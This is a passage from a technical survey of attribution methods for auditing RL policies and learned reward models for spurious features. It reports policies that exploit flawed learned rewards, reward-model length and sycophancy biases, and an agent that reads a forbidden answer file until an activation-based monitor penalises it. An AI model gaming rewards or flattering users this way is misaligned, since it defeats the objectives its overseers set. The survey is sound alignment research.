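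The map therefore didn't predict even what a new map would show after the tunnel moved. If saliency is a good measure of response, this refutes the claim that the agent responds to tunnels in general. But the agent may have learned to use a tunnel in only one place. The Breakout test compared maps, so it doesn't show whether the agent's aim changed.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish editing a game's pixels from editing its internal state. Blurring part of the screen produces an image that the game could never generate, whereas moving a brick in the internal state produces a valid screen. They warn that edits to the internal state can be "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change something else that matters. For example, moving the player's character to study the effect of an enemy's position can also change the character's distance from the exits. Tests of reliance must avoid such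 interventions too, because otherwise researchers can't attribute the change in behaviour to one feature.

### Blinding a policy to one input

The closest thing to a direct test of KernelSHAP on policies comes from Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents for six simulated tasks. One was to land a spacecraft, and the others were to make robots of different shapes move forward quickly. They computed KernelSHAP values for 1,000 states per task and combined them into one importance score per input:

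$$FI_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} \frac{1}{\sigma_a}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|\phi^{(n)}_{j,a}\big|$$

Here $A$ is the number of action dimensions, $N$ is the number of states, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of action $a$, which makes large and small movements comparable. Then they "blinded" each agent to one input at a time by fixing it at its average value, and measured the return over 100 episodes. If the attributions predict the effect of blinding, inputs with higher importance should have lower returns, which means a negative correlation:

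| Task | Number of inputs | Correlation of importance with return after blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 |
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.829 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 |

Attributions predicted the effect of the intervention in five of the six tasks, and very well in two. However, hiding some low-importance inputs from the agent made its performance collapse. Videos of these cases showed robots falling over or episodes ending early because the robot had left its permitted range. Hiding several inputs at once could also ruin performance even when hiding each one separately had done little damage.

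Part of this mismatch arises because KernelSHAP explains actions, whereas the test measures returns, and a small error in an action can make a walking robot fall. A low correlation therefore doesn't mean that the attributions are wrong about reliance. Testing that would require measuring how much the actions change when the input changes, which the study doesn't report. The agreement in the other tasks isn't fully independent evidence, because KernelSHAP and blinding both overwrite inputs and run the same network.

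Engelhardt and colleagues also checked how much background data KernelSHAP needs. As few as five rows gave errors they considered tolerable, and cluster centres generally worked better than random samples. They measured these errors against KernelSHAP values based on 1,000 rows from the same agent's episodes, so the check does not cover inputs that never vary in those episodes, such as the brake light of a car that never brakes.

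Hopper, a one-legged robot, showed almost no correlation because hiding any one input from the trained agent caused nearly the same drastic loss in performance. The researchers then trained new agents, each without one of the inputs. For eight of the eleven inputs, the new agents achieved returns of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the agent with all the inputs. The original agent relied on these eight inputs even though another agent could learn to hop fairly well without any one of them.

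## Studies of learned reward functions and reward models

The agents in the lever, Breakout and walking-robot studies learned from rewards programmers had written as formulas. When nobody can write such a formula, developers fit a reward function to data, and that function may rely on a spurious feature. This reliance can do more damage in a reward function than in a policy, because training then optimizes a policy over many steps for whatever behaviour the reward function scores highest.

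### Learning a reward from comparisons

The data usually consist of comparisons. An annotator looks at two trajectories, which are recordings of an agent's states and actions, and picks the better one. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, have a neural network assign a reward $\hat r(s,a)$ to every step and apply the Bradley-Terry model to the totals:

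$$P(\tau_A \prec \tau_B) = \frac{\exp \hat r(\tau_B)}{\exp \hat r(\tau_A) + \exp \hat r(\tau_B)}, \qquad \hat r(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \hat r(s,a)$$

Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the annotator's choices. A language reward model scores a whole response at once, so the sum has only one term and the formula reduces to the earlier one for two responses.

The annotators' choices don't show why they preferred an answer, so a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour can also explain the labels. Reward models are usually checked by test accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks as the annotators did. These pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so the spurious feature predicts the annotators' choices there too. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model that scores length alone has a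 test accuracy of 80%, and testing it on more pairs from that source would give about the same result.

Test pairs also cover only recorded behaviour. A policy trained on the reward can reach states outside those recordings, where nobody has checked the scores.

### Three robots with accurate rewards and bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues studied this in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. Each task has a true reward function, which the researchers used in place of human annotators. They took an expert policy, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 trajectories. Comparing every pair of trajectories gave 52,326 preferences. They trained a small neural network on these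 preferences to learn a reward, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps and, for comparison, another policy on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

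The Reacher arm folded up and spun. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head, and the scratching robot flailed.

These failures could have come from poor policy training instead of a bad reward, so the researchers scored both policies with the learned reward. In Reacher, the spinning policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The failed and successful policies scored 277.2 and 124.0 in Feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 in Itch Scratching. Training had therefore found policies that scored well on the learned reward. In a fourth task, HalfCheetah, the expert policy scored higher on the learned reward with the largest dataset, so the weak policy there was a failure of training.

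More data greatly increased the success rate only in Feeding, from 0.057 with 780 pairs to 0.603 with 52,326. In Reacher it rose from 0.040 to 0.100, and in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 0.013.

Mistakes in the labels made the policies worse without necessarily lowering the test accuracy. One reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%. For Feeding, the researchers also used EPIC, a distance between reward functions, to compare each learned reward with the true one. On the reward models' training states, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that policies visited during their own training, the reward learned from noisy labels was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

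### Removing the distractors

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the position of the fingertip relative to the target and on the torques at the two joints. The reward network also received the joint angles, joint angular velocities and the target's coordinates. Tien and colleagues call such inputs distractors and trained new reward networks with fewer of them. Removing all the distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number that remained.

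Removing the extra inputs and retraining shows that they did harm, but not which of them the original network relied on, because each new network may learn something different. For the same reason, the retrained Hopper agents do not show which inputs the original policy relied on.

Removing distractors did not help in Feeding. In Itch Scratching, the reward network failed even without distractors and with perfect labels, but performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

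Leaving out a *relevant* input can also increase reliance on spurious ones. In another Feeding experiment, the success rate was 97.3% when the reward network received information about the food and 4.0% when it did not. Without that information, the network gave more weight to a joint angle and two components of the action, none of which mattered to the true reward. The policy did not need to observe the food, since a policy trained on the true reward without observing it succeeded 99% of the time.

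### What the gradients revealed

To find out why the policies failed, the researchers computed the gradient of the learned reward with respect to each input at every step of a trajectory. They also plotted how widely each input varied over the trajectory.

In Reacher, the learned reward increased slightly with the angular velocity of each joint, possibly because high-velocity states had slightly higher true rewards in the training data. A spinning arm reaches velocities far outside the training range, so even this small gradient adds up to a large total reward. The gradient map alone would have made velocity look unimportant.

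Marginal Shapley values could have revealed this, depending on the choice of data. Suppose the reward adds 0.1 points per unit of velocity, and the average velocity in the training data is zero. If the background rows come from the training data, velocity's attribution is 0.1 at a velocity of 1 and 5 for an arm spinning at a velocity of 50. If the background rows come from the spinning policy and all have a velocity of 50, the attribution for the spinning arm is zero because its velocity matches the background. An auditor should therefore explain states from the trained policy, but take the background data from the reward model's training set.

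The fault in Feeding is harder to classify. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the patient and positive behind. The true reward decreases as the distance $|d|$ grows, but most training trajectories approach from the front, where $-|d|$ and $d$ are equal. The network learned something close to $d$, so its reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the head. The gradient map shows a nearly constant positive gradient, whereas the gradient of a correct reward would change sign at the mouth.

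A correct reward also depends on this position, so it is not a spurious feature. The network uses a relevant input but has learned the wrong function of it, which explains why removing distractors did not help. Shapley values for the training examples could not reveal this error. If $d$ is uniform between −1 and 0 in the training data, the correct reward $-|d|$ and the learned reward $d$ both average −0.5, and both give the position an attribution of 0.4 for a spoon at −0.1. The rewards differ only behind the head, where $d$ is positive. At $d = 0.5$, the attribution is 0 for the correct reward and 1 for the learned one.

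### A large change in reward and a small change in behaviour

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked for errors in the reward function itself. They reported that Shapley values and several other methods performed poorly, but gave no figures. They mainly used gradients, the blurring of parts of images, and hand-made inputs that tested a specific hypothesis.

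In one experiment, an agent in a small grid earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The reward network received the images before and after each move. A correct calculation needs both, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives, but the gradients were large only for the second image. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 otherwise. They confirmed this with hand-made images. With no goal anywhere, the output was close to 1. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0, and with many goals it was negative.

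They then put a goal in both corners permanently, which should make the shortcut fail. The learned reward's outputs changed completely, to about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 everywhere else. Yet policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, because reaching a goal still gave the highest reward available. The shortcut would matter in other environments. For example, if some object removed all the goals, this reward would encourage the agent to seek out that object.

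In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network depended mainly on the score display. The Breakout network did not, because the display there updates one step too late to be useful. The researchers hid the display and trained new policies, which achieved these returns:

| Game | True reward, display visible | True reward, display hidden | Learned reward, display visible | Learned reward, display hidden |
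|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 360.3 | 258.5 | 141.9 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | 1746.0 | 934.0 | 712.0 | 540.0 |

Hiding the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but the return of the policy trained on that reward fell by only 24%. This comparison is rough because the return of the policy trained on the true reward fell by 47%, even though the true reward does not depend on the display. Either the display helps the policy itself or results vary a lot between runs.

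Michaud and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can identify what changes a reward's output but cannot predict whether behaviour will change. The reason is mathematical. For any function $\Phi$ of the state and a discount factor $\gamma$, one can add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This is called potential shaping. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for the first:

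$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

In an episode that ends, $\Phi$ must be zero in the final state. The policy cannot affect the starting state $s_0$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If $\Phi$ is ten times the brightness of a dashboard light, the light can receive large attributions at individual steps without changing which policy is best. The attributions would correctly show that the reward function relies on the light, but this would be irrelevant to how the car drives.

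### Simplifying a reward before explaining it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, respond to this problem by removing the irrelevant part first. They search for the potential $\Phi$ that makes the reward as simple as possible:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\,\big|$$

One version favours rewards that are zero for most moves, and another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. Both produce a reward that ranks policies exactly as the original does.

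When the researchers took a grid with a reward at a single goal and added potentials based on distance or on random numbers, the method recovered something close to the original reward each time. Rewards learned from preferences remained noisy, although the goal tended to be somewhat more visible. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the learned rewards became considerably simpler but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave suggest that this noise accurately reflects errors in the learned reward, because shaping alone could not remove it.

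They did not test whether attribution methods work better on the simplified reward. A test with a planted feature would be worthwhile, since a feature that entered the reward only through a potential should receive no credit after simplification.

A similar problem arises in language reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that when a reward model scores one complete response, potential shaping amounts to adding a number $b(q)$ that depends only on the prompt. This cancels in the training loss because both responses answer the same prompt. It also cancels in the best policy under the usual training objective, which keeps the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

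$$\pi(y \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\,\exp\!\big(r(q,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages departures from the reference model. An attribution method that treats the words of the prompt as inputs can therefore assign them a large share of the score, even though neither the data nor the policy depends on that share. Explaining the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt avoids this.

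### Why token attributions miss attributes

Language reward models receive text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) illustrates Shapley values for such a model with the text "I like apples", which scores 2.1. The calculation masks different sets of the three tokens, scores each masked text, and divides the 2.1 points among the tokens. For longer texts, the method uses Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but require less computation. The number of evaluations for Owen values is proportional to the square of the text's length.

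*SCAR* (2025) divides a reward among tokens or whole phrases, and *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) divides one among several candidate answers, to give the policy more detailed feedback during training. Neither method is designed to audit the reward model. If the reward model favours padding, both methods pass the credit for padding on to the policy.

Token attributions also do not directly measure reliance on attributes such as length, tone or format, which are the features an auditor usually suspects. No single token contains the length of an answer, for example. A reward model might give 0.01 points per word and ignore everything else. If leaving out a word means deleting it, every word gets an attribution of 0.01, but the attributions would be the same for a model that gives each word 0.01 points for the information it adds. If leaving out a word means replacing it with a placeholder of the same length,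 the score never changes, so every word gets zero even though the model relies on length alone.

Token attributions do not isolate the effect of tone. Deleting "unfortunately" makes a sentence less negative, but it also shortens the sentence and may change its meaning, and the word's attribution combines all these effects. Token attributions work better for a feature with a fixed location, such as a bullet point or a stock phrase, which the researcher can treat as a single input.

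One could instead compute Shapley values with the attributes as inputs. But to evaluate the value function, someone would have to write a text for every combination of attributes, such as a short, polite, incorrect version of a long, blunt, correct answer.

### Rewriting an answer twice

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, uses a language model to write them, but changes only one attribute at a time. It has four steps:

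1. Label each response according to whether it has the attribute ($W=1$) or lacks it ($W=0$).
2. Ask a language model, in their case GPT-4o, to give the response the opposite value and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score the two rewrites, subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it, and average over responses.

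For a response $y$ that has the attribute, the difference is

$$\delta = R\big(q, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(q, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is the rewrite of $y$ with value $w$. The original response does not appear in the formula.

In one example, a reward model gives −7.6 to a film review that begins with a vowel and contains many typos. GPT-4o rewrites the review to begin with a consonant but also fixes the typos without being asked, and these corrections raise the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite begins with a vowel again but keeps the corrected spelling, and it also scores −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, as it should be.

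The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must have the same distribution in both directions, and they must add to the score independently of the attribute. If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the side effects in the two rewrites and $Z$ is everything that rewriting leaves alone, the difference becomes

$$\delta = \big[R_{W,Z}(1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(0,Z)\big] + \big[R_\xi(\xi'') - R_\xi(\xi')\big]$$

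The second bracket is zero on average, and the first is the effect of the attribute.

This is close to a direct test of reliance, since it changes one feature of a real response and tries to hold the rest fixed. The assumptions are more plausible for some attributes than for others. Rewriting probably removes typos in either direction. But a language model may add useful detail when it lengthens an answer and remove detail when it shortens one. That side effect depends on the direction, so it would not cancel, and the result would include the value of the added detail.

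### How well the rewriting method works

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in two situations where the true effect should be close to zero. In one, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of starting with a vowel on a reward model's score. As they added more typos, comparing averages and comparing each review with a single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

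In the other, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that predicts whether a review is positive and that should respond little to length. They selected 9,374 reviews in different ways to strengthen the correlation between length and positive sentiment. The estimate from the simple comparison followed that correlation closely. The single rewrite gave a small negative effect that grew with the correlation, while RATE's estimate hardly changed.

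Both tests show that RATE avoids false alarms, but a method that always returned zero would also pass them. Neither test includes a feature with a known nonzero effect, so they don't show how reliably RATE detects a feature that the model does use.

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several of the top-ranked reward models on the RewardBench benchmark. Simply comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. They also examined a model whose developers had tried to correct several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it seemed, and the corrections may have led the model to penalise complexity.

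Fein and colleagues' experiment with padded maths answers suggests that length bias isn't only an artefact, since padding changed the rankings of all five models. The two findings are compatible because comparing averages can exaggerate a real effect, and GPT-4o's longer version of an answer may differ in many ways from a padded one.

### Training a reward model to ignore a feature

Some developers try to prevent reliance instead of measuring it afterwards. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want a reward model whose score would stay the same if a spurious factor $Z$, such as length, had been different. They note that training for this directly would require altered versions of each response, which are hard to obtain. They instead require a weaker condition, that the model's internal representation of a response is statistically independent of $Z$. To enforce this,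 they sort responses into bins by $Z$ and add a penalty when the distribution of representations differs between bins.

To test the method, the researchers planted a feature in a dataset of 1,727 examples. One response in each pair began with "Yes, you are right", and that response was the preferred one in 80% of pairs. The paper reports that the method reduces several biases, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them.

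However, independence from a feature is different from not relying on it. An ideal reward model for the planted data gives 1 point to every preferred response and ignores the phrase. Its average score is 0.8 for responses with the phrase and 0.2 for those without, so the penalty would push it away from the correct scores. Wang and colleagues also test a version that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. The ideal model incurs no penalty under that version, because its score is constant within each group.

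The same confusion can affect evaluations. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) introduces CausalRM, which separates the parts of a representation that should affect the reward from those that should not. To test for length bias in maths answers, the paper plots the average reward of preferred responses at different lengths. CausalRM's average reward varies less with length than that of strong baselines. This result is encouraging, but the plot is another comparison of averages, so a flat curve doesn't rule out reliance on length.

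Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a policy based on Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model from the Skywork series. It subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of a response and repeated each condition with four random seeds. The penalties shortened the responses as intended, but they also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

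The same paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of audit responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response. The policy's behaviour depends on how the reward model scores the responses that the policy learns to produce. The paper reviews 30 published methods for reducing bias and finds that none reported the evidence needed to confirm success. It recommends testing on responses from policies optimised against the corrected reward, while tracking several features at once.

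This theorem does not strictly cover marginal Shapley values, because they also use the model's scores for hybrid inputs. But the hybrids only recombine values from the audit data, so they cannot include a degree of confidence that appears only after optimisation, just as Reacher's training states did not include a rapidly spinning arm.

### Attribution as a training penalty

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses attributions during training. It studies DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The language model OLMo 3 becomes much more sycophantic during DPO, measured by how often it abandons an answer when a user objects. The cause is hard to find in the data, because a language model judge labelled less than 1% of the responses as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected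 than preferred.

The researchers estimated a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy. They then penalised its contribution to the preference margin $s$, the quantity that DPO increases for preferred responses:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle\,\langle z, v\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the activation, and the term inside the outer brackets is the gradient along the direction multiplied by the activation along it. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO while the model kept most of its improvement on other benchmarks. Filtering the data did not achieve this, nor did penalties based on adding noise along the direction or on replacing the activation along it with another example's. The approach also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

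This is better evidence than a heatmap, because reducing the attribution changed the behaviour. It doesn't establish that the attribution measures reliance accurately, since the penalty could also work by changing what the model represents. The same team also ran experiments on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. When they penalised one fixed direction, the information about the background shifted to a different one. An auditor who checked only the original direction would have found little attribution even if the network still relied on the background.

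Fel and colleagues consider seven attribution measures, but not Shapley values. In their experiment on reward hacking, an agent can look up the answer in a forbidden file. The penalty subtracted from the reward is a score for detecting this behaviour in the model's activations, and does not use attributions. The agent opened the file in nearly every episode after ordinary training, but almost never after training with the penalty.

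### Shapley variants on a reward model with a known shortcut

None of these studies compares marginal and causal Shapley values on a reward model with a known spurious feature. The data with the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." would suit this comparison, because researchers can add the phrase to any answer or remove it without rewriting the rest. If the two inputs are correctness and the phrase, the data contain all four combinations, so the calculation needs no off-distribution inputs.

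The experimenters placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the causal graph has an arrow from correctness to the phrase. The attributions should therefore follow the same pattern as those for the toy model that scores length alone. If a reward model gives 1 point for the phrase and ignores correctness, a correct answer with the phrase gets marginal values of 0 for correctness and 0.5 for the phrase, and causal values of 0.15 for correctness and 0.35 for the phrase.
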